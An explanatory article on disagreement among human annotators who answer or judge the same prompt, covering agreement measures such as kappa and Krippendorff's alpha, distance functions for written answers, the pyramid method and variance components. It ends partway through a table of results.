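# Human disagreement over the same prompt as training signal or annotator noise

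## Why several people answer one prompt differently

People who train AI systems often give the same prompt to several people, called annotators, and collect an independent response from each. These are called parallel responses. The prompt may be a question to answer or an AI system's output to judge, and annotators may write text, pick a label, give a rating or choose between two outputs. They disagree a good deal, and dataset builders have traditionally treated the disagreement as error and removed it before training. Over the past decade or so, a growing number of researchers have argued that part of the disagreement reflects real differences in how people read and value things, and that a model can learn from that part. It is difficult to separate from error, and researchers have not settled what distinguishes an error from a hard case.

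### What annotators supply

Developers use annotators' free-text answers for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. When five people answer the same prompt, the model receives five different targets for one input.

A judgment evaluates something that already exists. It can be a label ("hateful" or "not hateful"), a rating, or a preference for one of two outputs. Developers use labels to train classifiers, which sort new material into the same categories. They use preferences to train reward models, which learn to score AI outputs roughly as the annotators would, and then use those scores to train a language model further. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a preference dataset for which 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India compared model responses,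 with a median of 67 comparisons per person.

A judgment may also come with a written explanation. In an August 2025 study, OpenAI had participants rank four responses to each prompt, explain the ranking and write their own criteria. OpenAI's CoVal dataset, released as a tool for understanding disagreement, also pairs rankings with criteria, from about 1,000 participants in 19 countries. Developers can train a model on explanations together with labels. Explanations also help diagnose disagreement, because label proportions alone reveal little. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) notes that they show how often annotators chose each label but little about why.

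People do not reliably prefer what people write, so findings about written answers may not apply to judgments, and disagreement among writers needs to be studied separately from disagreement among judges. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports a test in which several scoring models learned to distinguish human-written responses from a language model's, and ranked the human response first in nearly every new pair. On three datasets of human preferences, however, the same scores did not consistently predict which response people preferred.

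### Five sources of difference

Suppose a developer asks annotators to write the answer they would want from an assistant, and the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg?" One annotator writes, "Six minutes, in water that is already boiling." Five others answer differently, each for a different reason.

| Answer | Source of the difference | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| "Sixty minutes, in boiling water." | A slip: the annotator meant six | A second look |
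| "Eleven minutes." | An ambiguous prompt: the annotator assumed a hard-boiled egg | The word "soft-boiled" in the prompt |
| "I never boil eggs, I fry them." | A different reading of the instructions: the annotator took the task for a survey of habits | Clearer instructions, with an example |
| "At least ten minutes. A runny yolk isn't worth the risk of salmonella." | A stable difference in values or reasoning: the annotator gives more weight to a small risk | Probably nothing |
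| "Get the water boiling, put the egg in, take it out after six minutes." | Free choice of wording among equivalent answers | Nothing, and nobody needs to remove it |

Two annotators said to boil an egg for eleven minutes and ten minutes, similar answers that they reached for different reasons. If the developer adds "soft-boiled" to the prompt, the annotator who wrote eleven switches to six, while the other stays at ten because of worries about salmonella. We know about this difference only because one of them happened to give a reason.

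Choice of wording matters only when people write their answers, but the other sources of disagreement also affect which labels annotators pick. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) sort the causes of disagreement over labels into data factors (ambiguous or poor text), task factors (instructions, rating scales, the interface) and annotator factors (individual outlook, group background, carelessness). They also mark each cause as systematic or random, because a model can learn only variation that has some structure. The causes interact. For example, a sentence may be clear under one set of labels and ambiguous under another. Group background is associated with different judgments of hate speech and toxicity, but it does not consistently explain differences on less socially charged tasks, such as rating how similar two words are.

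*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) includes real disagreements that do not look like mistakes. One hundred annotators read that technological advances generally come in waves, then decided whether it follows that advances in electronics come in waves. Eighty-two thought it follows, 17 thought the first statement left the matter open, and one saw a contradiction. The disagreement is over whether "technological advances" covers electronics. In a preference dataset, two annotators compared answers to the question of whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. One preferred a flat no, and the other preferred an answer that called the question open. Two annotators also disagreed over which response with recipes for blue cocktails was better, one that went straight to the ingredients or one that began with some friendly remarks.

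### Agreement beyond chance

The usual first step with parallel labels is to compute how far the annotators agree. Raw percentages mislead, because two people who label at random will still agree part of the time. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with p_e, the agreement that two annotators would reach if each kept to their own proportions of labels but handed them out blindly:

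κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Say that annotators A and B each decide whether 100 answers to the egg question are acceptable:

| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 45 | 15 |
| **A rejects** | 5 | 35 |

They agree on 45 + 35 = 80 answers, so p_o is 0.80. A accepts 60 of the 100 and B accepts 50. By chance, both would accept 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 of the answers and both would reject 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20, so p_e is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend this to larger groups of annotators, and alpha also works when each annotator sees only some of the items.

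Correcting for chance agreement can drastically change an agreement score. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on how AI systems use remembered preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations. They agreed 99.25% of the time on one question, with a kappa of 0.985, and 97.75% of the time on another, with a kappa of −0.010. Nearly all their labels on the second question fell into one category, so chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement.

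A low kappa doesn't show why annotators disagree. In the egg table, A accepts 15 answers that B rejects. Perhaps B distrusts runny yolks or took "acceptable" to mean grammatical, or perhaps A got tired and clicked through the last twenty. Kappa is 0.60 whichever explanation is correct. Krippendorff (2008), in *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data*, observed that most reliability measures do not separate systematic from random disagreement, and proposed a measure for each.

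For training, whether annotators' errors are random or systematic can matter more than how much the annotators disagree. Reidsma and Carletta showed this in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* by simulating annotation errors in data with known labels. They generated 3,000 examples with five possible labels, corrupted the labels as a fallible annotator might, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the examples and tested it on the rest. When the errors were random, the network largely ignored them and scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. When the simulated annotator overused one label, the network learned that bias, and because the test labels were biased in the same way, it looked more accurate than it was. Computational linguists commonly treat a kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.8 as a guarantee of good data and 0.67 to 0.8 as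 tolerable. In the simulation, accuracy could be inflated when kappa was in the tolerable range, and also above 0.8 when the real pattern in the data was weak.

### One correct label, or several plausible ones

In the older practice, dataset builders assume that every item has one correct label. They take a majority vote, have the annotators talk until they agree, or throw out the items on which they disagree. This is reasonable for a question such as whether a picture contains a bird, but it is still common for much less clear-cut questions too. For the test set of *MER 2026* (2026), a competition on recognising emotion in video, three annotators each judged which of two descriptions fitted a clip better. The organisers collected 1,000 such samples and kept the 380 with a consensus. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research on data annotation from 2020 to 2025, call the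 habit a "consensus trap".

Aroyo and Welty made an early case in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) that disagreement among annotators is "not noise but signal". Their annotators read medical sentences and marked which relation each one expressed between two terms. Everyone agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They split over a sentence saying that, when antibiotics were in short supply during the Second World War, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. A reader can infer from this that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't quite state it, and the split reflected that vagueness. In their experiments, the spread of answers stabilized only at 15 to 20 people per sentence. Medical expertise did not remove the disagreement, since the experts agreed with one another on just 30% of the sentences.

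Their method treats some disagreement as noise. It marks annotators as low quality if they consistently depart from the crowd and agree with hardly anyone else. This catches people who click at random, but it would presumably also catch someone with a considered view that nobody else in the pool shares.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gave the idea its current name, human label variation. The term covers plausible variation between annotators' labels, as opposed to errors caused by such things as lapses of attention. She avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all be right, when often they can. She divides existing methods into those that resolve variation, by voting or filtering, and those that embrace it, by training on the individual labels or on their proportions. Plank grants that distinguishing errors from signal remains an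 open problem. This is a gap in her position, because someone has to decide which variation is plausible and her definition includes no test.

Xu and colleagues write that researchers first saw variation among annotators as noise and later as a signal that improves performance. They want the field to treat it as an end in itself (a *Selbstzweck*) because it embodies the plurality of human values. Their main concern is preference data, where the major public datasets have one annotator per item or merge several into one label. They cite a finding that pure error accounts for fewer than a quarter of the disagreements in two such datasets. They also distinguish ties from disagreement, since two annotators who both find the responses equally good agree with each other. Their argument is about values and offers no new measurements. If they are right, builders have a reason to record variation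 even where no model improves, but the argument does not show that training on the variation helps.

### How much disagreement careful design removes

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, accept that disagreement can be informative, but want builders to remove the avoidable part first. They define noise as unwanted variation that obscures the true label, and trace it to inattention, unclear guidelines and mistakes by participants or administrators. Their remedies are mostly good survey practice: a small pilot, a practice round, short sessions, clear instructions, and annotators who resemble the system's eventual users. How much disagreement should remain depends on the task. Counting how often a name occurs in a document has one right answer, while images can be truly ambiguous. Judging whether a remark is sexist draws on the annotator's own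 beliefs and experience, so they would keep the disagreement in that case.

Kraus and Kroll's case is plausible, but their own study does little to measure it. A company had two candidate classifiers for blocking unsuitable questions to an AI feature. The classifiers agreed on 87% of 7,795 questions, but kappa was only 0.09 because one flagged 1,052 questions and the other 87. Kraus and Kroll took 50 of the questions on which the classifiers disagreed and asked people whether each called for a subjective or value-based response. They trained the participants on two examples and dropped those who failed a control question. Among the 80 who remained, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21. Low agreement on hand-picked disputed questions is unsurprising, and without an untrained comparison group, nobody can tell how much disagreement the training removed.

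In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20. Each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
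| Criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not reduce disagreement. Detailed guidelines removed most of it by replacing 20 opinions with one rule. The first group had been asked about their own feelings, and people feel differently about such posts, so the effect of the guidelines does not show that most of that group's disagreement was error.

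Rules that increase agreement don't always improve the labels. Aroyo and Welty found that more precise guidelines raise agreement without raising quality, because they force annotators to make choices they don't believe in. One set of official guidelines treated geographic relations as static, so a sentence in which Monica Lewinsky goes somewhere to escape the chaos in the capital counted as placing her in the capital. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a project that pursued agreement so hard that it put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as a crime show.

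Röttger and colleagues argue that dataset builders should decide how to treat disagreement based on what the data is for. A company that wants to enforce one content policy should write the policy down and treat disagreement as a sign that an annotator has misapplied it or that it has gaps. A researcher who wants to know what people believe should leave annotators room to differ, but agreement scores then no longer measure data quality.

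Screening annotators can also hide real differences in taste. For *HPSv3* (2025), a model of which images people prefer, annotators had to match at least 16 of 20 verdicts by professional artists before they could take part, and training used only image pairs with a confidence level among annotators above 95%. A screen like this removes careful people whose taste differs from the artists' along with careless ones, and readers can't tell from the resulting agreement figure which kind was removed.

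### Recurrence, relevance and benefit

The case for training on a difference between annotators depends on whether it recurs when the same person answers the same prompt again, whether it concerns what the dataset's builders wanted to capture, and whether training on it improves the model.

*Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends asking the same person the same question more than once, as a complement to measuring agreement between people. Repetition helps distinguish occasion noise, which is variation between one person's answers, from persistent disagreement, which is a difference between people that remains when they answer again. Noise in the wider sense also includes persistent differences unrelated to what the builders wanted to know. Usable signal is variation that recurs, is relevant and improves the model.

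An annotator who has misread the instructions will give the same wrong answer each time, so consistency alone does not show that a disagreement is useful signal. *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (Unofficial Google Data Science, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to measure height with bathroom scales and gets a steady number for the wrong quantity. Reidsma and Carletta's simulation suggests that a stable misreading may well do more harm in training than scattered mistakes, because the model can learn it.

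If the annotators were asked again, the sixty-minute answer would disappear but the salmonella answer would remain. The salmonella answer is relevant if the developer wants to know what people consider good advice, but if the developer's guidelines specify six minutes, it is a failure to follow them. Even when the answer is relevant, only an experiment can show whether training on it alongside the six-minute answers improves a model.

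## Measuring how far written answers differ

Cohen's kappa depends only on whether two labels match. Two people who write their own answers almost never produce the same text, so exact matching is useless for testing whether they agree. To compute agreement between written answers, researchers first need a distance function, which takes two texts and returns 0 if they are identical and a larger number the further apart they are. Texts can differ in wording, style, topic or the writer's position, and the common distance functions measure position badly.

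### Words, embeddings and claims

Suppose three annotators answer the question "Can I eat an egg with a runny yolk?"

- Ana: "It is safe to eat eggs with a runny yolk."
- Ben: "It is not safe to eat eggs with a runny yolk."
- Carla: "Go ahead, soft-boiled eggs are fine."

Ana and Carla agree, and Ben contradicts them both. The simplest distance functions count shared words. One of these, the Jaccard distance, is 1 minus the fraction of all the different words in two texts that appear in both.

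| Pair | Do they agree? | Shared words | Jaccard distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | No | 10 of 11 | 0.09 |
| Ana and Carla | Yes | 1 of 15 | 0.93 |
| Ben and Carla | No | 1 of 16 | 0.94 |

By this measure, Ana's answer is very close to Ben's and shares almost nothing with Carla's. BLEU and ROUGE, older scores for machine translations and summaries, have the same weakness because they count matching words and word sequences.

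Embeddings are the usual alternative. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a long list of numbers, trained so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Researchers compare two lists, u and v, by their cosine similarity, and subtract it from 1 to get a distance:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

This should bring Carla closer to Ana, since soft-boiled eggs have runny yolks, but Ben stays close to Ana too. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) explains that embedding similarity mainly reflects topic and largely misses negation, as with "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white." In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about grants for Fulbright scholars differ only in that the money "may be available" in one and "may very well be available" in the other. Their cosine similarity is 0.96, and it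 rises to 0.98 after one of them is negated.

Researchers can check an embedding model for this fault with pairs like the egg answers. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) used a language model to rewrite opinion statements in two ways, one with the opposite stance in nearly the same words and the other with the same stance in new words. A distance function that captures stance should place the original closer to the version that shares its stance.

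Embeddings of whole answers don't always beat word counts, even as a measure of meaning. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated how similar 90 pairs of responses to open-ended prompts were in meaning and, separately, in form, with three ratings per pair.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings of meaning |
|---|---|
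| Embedding similarity of whole responses | 0.417 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.525 |
| BLEU | 0.538 |
| Embedding similarity, matched sentence by sentence | 0.606 |

The order might change with more than 90 pairs, and the responses came from language models, whose habits differ from people's. Still, Qiu and colleagues got better results from the same embedding model when they used it on sentences than on whole responses, which suggests that a single number for a long answer loses much of its content. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but annotators rated it 3 out of 5 for similarity of meaning and 1 out of 5 for similarity of form. Embedding similarity did not correlate significantly with the ratings of form, which depended most on whether both responses used lists.

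A third approach is to list the claims in each answer and compare the lists. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) used a language model to extract three to five key points from each essay, then compared the points by embedding. It found that people who wrote with help from one language model produced more similar ideas than people who wrote alone, while people who had help from two different models did not. Extraction removes differences in wording and padding, so Ana and Carla would both end up with something like "runny yolks are safe". But embeddings may again place "runny yolks are safe" close to "runny yolks are unsafe", so a person or a model still has to judge whether two claims agree.

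### Krippendorff's alpha with a distance function

Krippendorff's alpha works with any distance function, which makes it the natural choice for extending agreement scores from labels to text. Its general form is:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed average distance between answers to the same prompt, and D_e is the distance expected by chance. For text, researchers usually estimate D_e by pairing answers to different prompts, since there is no reason to expect these to be similar. If the average distance is 0.30 within prompts and 0.75 between prompts, alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.75 = 0.60. Alpha is 1 when the annotators gave identical answers and 0 when answers to the same prompt are as far apart, on average, as answers to unrelated prompts.

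Alpha depends on the distance function even when the data are plain numbers. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) works through an example in which four people assign values from 1 to 5 to twelve items. For the same answers, alpha is 0.743 if any two different values count as equally far apart, 0.815 if the values are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as points on an evenly spaced scale. With numbers, the meaning of the scale indicates which function is correct, but text has no such scale to guide the choice.

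A more serious problem with text is that people who answer the same prompt write about the same subject, often in words taken from the prompt, so even opposite answers can be closer together than answers to different prompts. Suppose Ana and Ben also answer a question about charging phones. Ana writes, "It is safe to charge a phone overnight," and Ben writes, "It is not safe to charge a phone overnight." Their Jaccard distance is 0.09 on eggs and 0.11 on phones, an average of 0.10. The four distances between an egg answer and a phone answer average 0.62. Alpha is then 1 − 0.10/0.62, or about 0.84, which most researchers would accept as good agreement, even though Ana and Ben contradicted each other on both questions. Alpha computed on the labels "safe" and "not safe" would be −0.5, worse than chance.

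A high alpha for written answers may mean only that everyone stayed on topic. But annotators who agree about everything and phrase it differently would get an alpha near zero if agreement were measured by word overlap.

### Choosing a distance function

In *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022), Braylan, Alonso and Lease looked for a better way to choose the function that measures how far answers differ, and to interpret the result. They studied annotation tasks with very many possible answers: translations, boxes and key points marked on images, names highlighted in text, syntax trees, ranked lists, and sets of emotion scores.

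They object that alpha compares two averages and ignores how the distances are spread. They constructed two imaginary datasets that both have an alpha of 0.33. In one, distances within items and distances between items overlap heavily, so annotators often agree no better than chance. In the other, the two groups of distances hardly overlap. They also object that alpha cannot show which distance function to use, because a poor function may give a higher alpha than a good one.

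Their method compares the full distributions of distances:

1. Pick a candidate distance function. Compute the distances between annotations of the same item and between annotations of different items.
2. For each possible distance x, find the share of same-item distances at or below x, F_same(x), and the share of different-item distances at or below x, F_diff(x).
3. Find the largest gap between the two shares. This is the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, KS = max over x of [F_same(x) − F_diff(x)].
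4. Repeat for the other candidates and keep the function with the highest KS.
5. With that function, compute σ (sigma), the share of same-item distances so small that a random different-item distance would be smaller less than 5% of the time.

For example, if 80% of same-item distances and 10% of different-item distances are 0.5 or less, the gap at 0.5 is 0.70. Earlier researchers judged distance functions by simulating annotation errors and checking whether agreement fell as the errors increased. That method requires a new simulator for every kind of task, while the KS comparison needs only the annotations.

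The free-text test used 2,490 English translations of 250 Japanese sentences. The 70 translators included beginners in English. Braylan and colleagues compared four distance functions and, based on earlier research, expected each to perform better than the one before it in the order shown.

| Distance function | α | KS | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein: number of edits that turn one text into the other | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
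| BLEU | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| GLEU: a version of BLEU for single sentences | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| BERTScore: compares the embeddings of individual words | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

KS and σ ranked the functions in the expected order, but alpha ranked Levenshtein, the crudest, above BLEU and GLEU. Alpha also never came near 0.667, the usual minimum for labels, although the translations were mostly reasonable. For boxes on images, alpha was again higher for a simple distance between corners (0.69) than for a more refined measure of overlap (0.51), while KS ranked the overlap measure higher. The study covered seven kinds of annotation, but the evidence is narrower than that suggests because three of the datasets were simulated and "correct" meant agreement with earlier literature. Braylan and colleagues treat σ as a lower bound on agreement. They recommend looking more closely at the data when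 σ is low, but advise against discarding the data for that reason alone.

For opinions, their way of choosing a function has a drawback that their tests could not reveal. It favors functions that show whether two texts respond to the same item. That makes sense for translations, where everyone is trying to convey the same meaning, but a function that detects only topic would do equally well on prompts that divide people. In the example of eggs and phones, every distance within a prompt is below 0.12 and every distance between prompts is above 0.57, so a function that misses every contradiction gets a KS of 1, the highest possible score. A developer who wants to measure differences of opinion could replace the same-prompt and different-prompt pairs with pairs that people have marked as agreeing or conflicting.

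### Counting the points that writers make

Summarization researchers had to deal with variation between writers long before language models made it a common concern. In the early 2000s, the Document Understanding Conference, an evaluation campaign for summarization systems, scored each summary against one human summary of the same articles. On this measure, some human summaries scored as low as 0.1 and some machine summaries as high as 0.5. *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) introduced the pyramid method, which is based on the premise that no single best summary exists.

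An analyst compares several people's summaries and marks content units, which are pieces of information no longer than a clause. Two phrases belong to the same unit if they express the same content in context, even if the wording differs. A unit's weight is the number of writers who included it. For example, four people summarized articles about the Lockerbie bombing. All four reported that two Libyans had been accused of it, though one wrote "accused" where the others wrote "indicted", so this unit has a weight of 4. Three of them put the indictment in 1991, so the date has a weight of 3. Few units appear in every summary and many appear in only one, so the units form a pyramid when stacked by weight.

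To score a new summary, the analyst adds up the weights of its units and divides by the highest total that the same number of units could reach. For example, a summary with three units weighing 4, 3 and 1 has a total of 8. If the three heaviest units in the pyramid weigh 4, 4 and 3, the highest possible total is 11, so the summary scores 8/11, or 0.73.

Nenkova and Passonneau tested the pyramid method on three sets of articles, each with ten human summaries of about 100 words. When they separately divided the summaries of one set into units, their agreement had an alpha of 0.81, computed with a distance function designed for the task. They also ranked summaries by how many words each shared with other people's summaries. The average correlation between this ranking and the pyramid ranking was between 0.12 and 0.35, depending on how many summaries they used for comparison, so word overlap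 was a weak indicator of content overlap.

They also found that a handful of writers is too few to show which points are common. A summary of articles about Philippine Airlines scored 0.76 against three other summaries but only 0.52 against nine, because it left out several points that the first three writers seldom mentioned but later writers often included. Reliable rankings required four or five summaries, but further summaries kept adding new points. Four summaries contained 34 to 40 different points, and ten contained about 60.

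*The Pyramid Method*, a later journal article by Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, presents the units as a way to quantify human variation as well as to score summaries. Applied to the egg question, the method would correctly group Ana with Carla, giving "runny yolks are safe" a weight of 2 and "runny yolks are not safe" a weight of 1. It has two limitations when people are answering questions. It treats units as independent, so the pyramid doesn't record that Ben's point contradicts Ana's. The weights also measure popularity, which the method equates with importance. That works for news summaries, where a writer limited to 100 words omits plenty of things they believe. In answers about values, a unit with a weight of 1 may be a minority opinion that the developer most wants to keep. Like label proportions, the units also leave out people's reasons, which written explanations can supply.

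### How much human writers vary

People's answers to the same prompt differ much more on some tasks than on others. In *What Comes Next?*, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) measured this variation in four datasets with at least five human answers to each prompt. They used three distances: the share of words that two texts do not have in common, the same calculation on pairs of grammatical categories (such as an adjective followed by a noun), and the cosine distance between embeddings. To check whether text generators vary as much as people do, they drew ten outputs from a model for each prompt and compared the average distance between those outputs with the average distance between the human answers.

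| Task | Human answers | Variation between people | Model | Model's variation compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation from English to German | 10 for each of 500 sentences | Low | OpusMT | Much too low |
| Simplifying a sentence | 10 for each of 2,000 sentences | Low, but higher in grammar than for translation | Flan-T5 | Somewhat too low |
| Writing a story | 5 or more for each of 759 prompts | High in words and content, low in grammar | GPT-2 | Moderately too high |
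| Continuing a conversation | 5 for each of 1,028 conversations | Highest on all three distances | DialoGPT | Moderately too high |

In one translation example, ten people translated "reacted cautiously" into German in six different ways, while all ten of the model's translations used the same phrase. In a conversation where one speaker needed to take a business call, people all replied with some version of "sure, go ahead". DialoGPT's replies included "You don't need a business call. You need a friend." Much of the model's extra variety in conversation came from replies like this one. A model can therefore match or exceed human variation without covering the range of answers people would give.

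The human figures also reflect how researchers collected the answers. The stories came from a Reddit forum where writers could read one another's work, so the stories were not fully independent. One prompt asked everyone to set their stories in the same world, which made the stories alike. In the conversation dataset, two or three people wrote the five replies. Each person wrote up to three and was told to avoid short, generic ones. Some of the variation is therefore between replies by the same person, and Giulianelli and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate it from variation between people.

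### Tests on newer models

The models in that comparison are small and old, and GPT-2 and DialoGPT predate chat assistants. Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025), in *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, repeated the story test with similar distances on 500 prompts, each with ten human stories. For each prompt they recorded how much the stories varied in meaning, words and grammar, and then measured how much the range of human stories on these three scales overlapped with the range of a model's stories. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1, the best of their four models reached 0.434. They describe GPT-2 in the earlier work as less varied than people, but Giulianelli and colleagues had found it more varied. Their own models were also small for 2025, the largest being Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers favoured prompts to which people had written stories of very different lengths, so the human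 baseline may be unusually varied.

Several studies of larger chat models find that the models vary less than people, even on open-ended tasks, where GPT-2 had varied more. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, may partly explain this. In *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), seven models, including Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 70B, took standard creativity tests. Measured by embedding distance, their answers were much closer to one another than people's were, and they also shared far more words. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), researchers tried to restore the missing variety by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models a persona for each human writer, based on the writer's age, native language, politics and other details. As the title indicates, the personas did not reproduce the human group's collective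 creativity.

Whether people's answers vary more than language models' answers, and by how much, depends on the measure. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared survey answers about how drone operators should handle people's data. A typical model answer mentioned four themes and a typical human answer mentioned one, so counting themes per answer would have made the models look more diverse. Yet the models' answers were more alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.535 against 0.347 for people. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), people completing sentences used their vocabulary more evenly than any model, including ChatGPT 5.1, but were average in how strongly their answers clustered on a few common words.

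*emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 human essays with about 800 from language models on the same topics. The average distance in meaning was nearly identical, at 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models, while the distance in style was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. The similar results for meaning are hard to interpret because the averages seem to run over whole collections of essays and may mostly reflect the range of topics, which was the same for both groups.

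The clearest exception comes from models told to imitate particular people. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), the reviews that Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus and two versions of GPT 5.2 wrote this way were spread about as widely as the human reviews. The evidence is a two-dimensional plot made with t-SNE, which does not preserve distances reliably, so it is suggestive at best.

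Qiu and colleagues measured how much a model varies when it answers the same prompt again, using at least 30 responses to each of 279 prompts from each of 18 recent models. The average embedding distance was 0.101 between two responses from the same model, 0.176 between responses from different models, and 0.895 between random responses to any prompts. By this measure, switching models makes little more difference than asking one model again. The corresponding distances for how responses open were 0.068, 0.324 and 0.357, so each model has its own way of opening, and different models are almost as far apart as random pairs. None of the earlier comparisons did this for people, which would require repeat answers from each annotator. Without them, a distance of 0.30 between Ana and Ben could be persistent disagreement or occasion noise.

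## Dividing the variance between prompts, people and chance

Asking the same people again shows how much each person's answers vary. To compare that variation with other causes of disagreement, researchers use mixed models, which divide the variance of a set of judgments (their average squared distance from the mean) between the prompts, the people and chance. In 1972, Lee Cronbach and colleagues built a theory of measurement on this idea, called generalizability theory, which uses the size of each part to work out how many people and test items a dependable result requires. The models work on numbers, so they suit ratings, labels and preferences, but researchers have to score written answers first.

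### The parts of one judgment

In the model, each judgment is a sum:

judgment = mean + prompt effect + annotator effect + prompt-by-annotator interaction + occasion noise

The "prompt" is whatever people are judging, so it includes the AI system's output if they are rating one. Suppose annotators rate answers from 0 to 10, and Ben gives a 4 to an answer that recommends boiling an egg for six minutes. His rating might break down like this:

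| Part | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.0 | The average of everyone's ratings of all answers |
| Prompt effect | +1.5 | People generally like this answer |
| Annotator effect | −1.0 | Ben is a strict rater |
| Interaction | −3.0 | Ben distrusts runny yolks |
| Occasion noise | +0.5 | Ben was in a good mood |

Researchers mostly want to know how much each effect varies across the dataset. If the effects are independent, their variances add up to the total:

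V_total = V_prompt + V_annotator + V_interaction + V_occasion

Each of these is a variance component. Dividing one by the total gives its share, also known as an intraclass correlation.

Differences between prompts cause no disagreement, because they affect everyone's rating equally. Disagreement comes from the other three components, which Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein named in *Noise* (2021), a book about unwanted variability in professional judgment. Level noise is the annotator effect, such as one judge being harsher than another overall. Pattern noise is the interaction between annotator and prompt, and "occasion noise" is also their term. They would call Ben's dislike of runny yolks pattern noise and Plank would call it human label variation, but the arithmetic is the same.

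If Ben rates the answer only once, nobody can separate his distrust of runny yolks from his mood. An interaction of −3.0 with +0.5 of occasion noise gives the same rating as an interaction of −2.5 with none. Averaging over a large dataset does not help, as the covariances show. Covariance measures how far two ratings tend to rise and fall together, and the model predicts it for each kind of pair:

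| Ratings compared | Expected covariance |
|---|---|
| Same prompt, different annotators | V_prompt |
| Same annotator, different prompts | V_annotator |
| A rating with itself | V_prompt + V_annotator + V_interaction + V_occasion |
| Same annotator and prompt, two occasions | V_prompt + V_annotator + V_interaction |

Without repeats, researchers have only the first three rows, which give three equations for four unknowns. They can estimate the sum of interaction and occasion noise but not either one separately. Recruiting more annotators makes the estimate of the sum more precise but doesn't separate the two, which requires the equation in the last row.

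Some researchers code yes-or-no labels as 1 and 0 and treat them like any other numbers. Others use logistic regression, which puts the variance components on the log-odds scale and fixes the residual variance at π²/3, about 3.29. Raw components from the two methods aren't comparable, since a component of 0.5 is modest on the log-odds scale but impossibly large on the 0-to-1 scale.

### Shared and individual truths

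Whether a component counts as error depends on what annotators are supposed to be measuring. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the model in two versions. In the version with a shared truth, each item has one correct label, and annotators miss it because the item is difficult, because they have stable tendencies of their own, or because they were tired or distracted that day. In the version with individual truths, annotator i has a personal truth for item j:

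μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

Here μ_j is the common interpretation of the item and δ_ij is a stable difference in how that annotator reads it. This difference no longer counts as an error, because an annotator errs only by failing to express their own view. For example, one person may always find "You're being ridiculous" offensive while another never does, and both are right by their own standards. But someone who considers sarcasm offensive and keeps overlooking it in "Whatever you say, boss" is making a mistake.

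Chew and colleagues tested which version fits real data using VariErr. For each of the dataset's 500 items, four annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another. They later judged whether their own and one another's labels and explanations made sense. The researchers fitted three logistic models to the data, each with a different outcome.

| Outcome | Variance between items | Variance between labelers | Other components |
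|---|---|---|---|
| A label differs from the consensus (shared truth) | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.05 between two "trials" |
| An annotator later rejects their own label and explanation (individual truths) | 0.00 | 1.41 | None |
| A judge accepts a label and explanation | 0.94 | 0.02 | 1.16 between judges, 0.23 between labeler–judge pairs |

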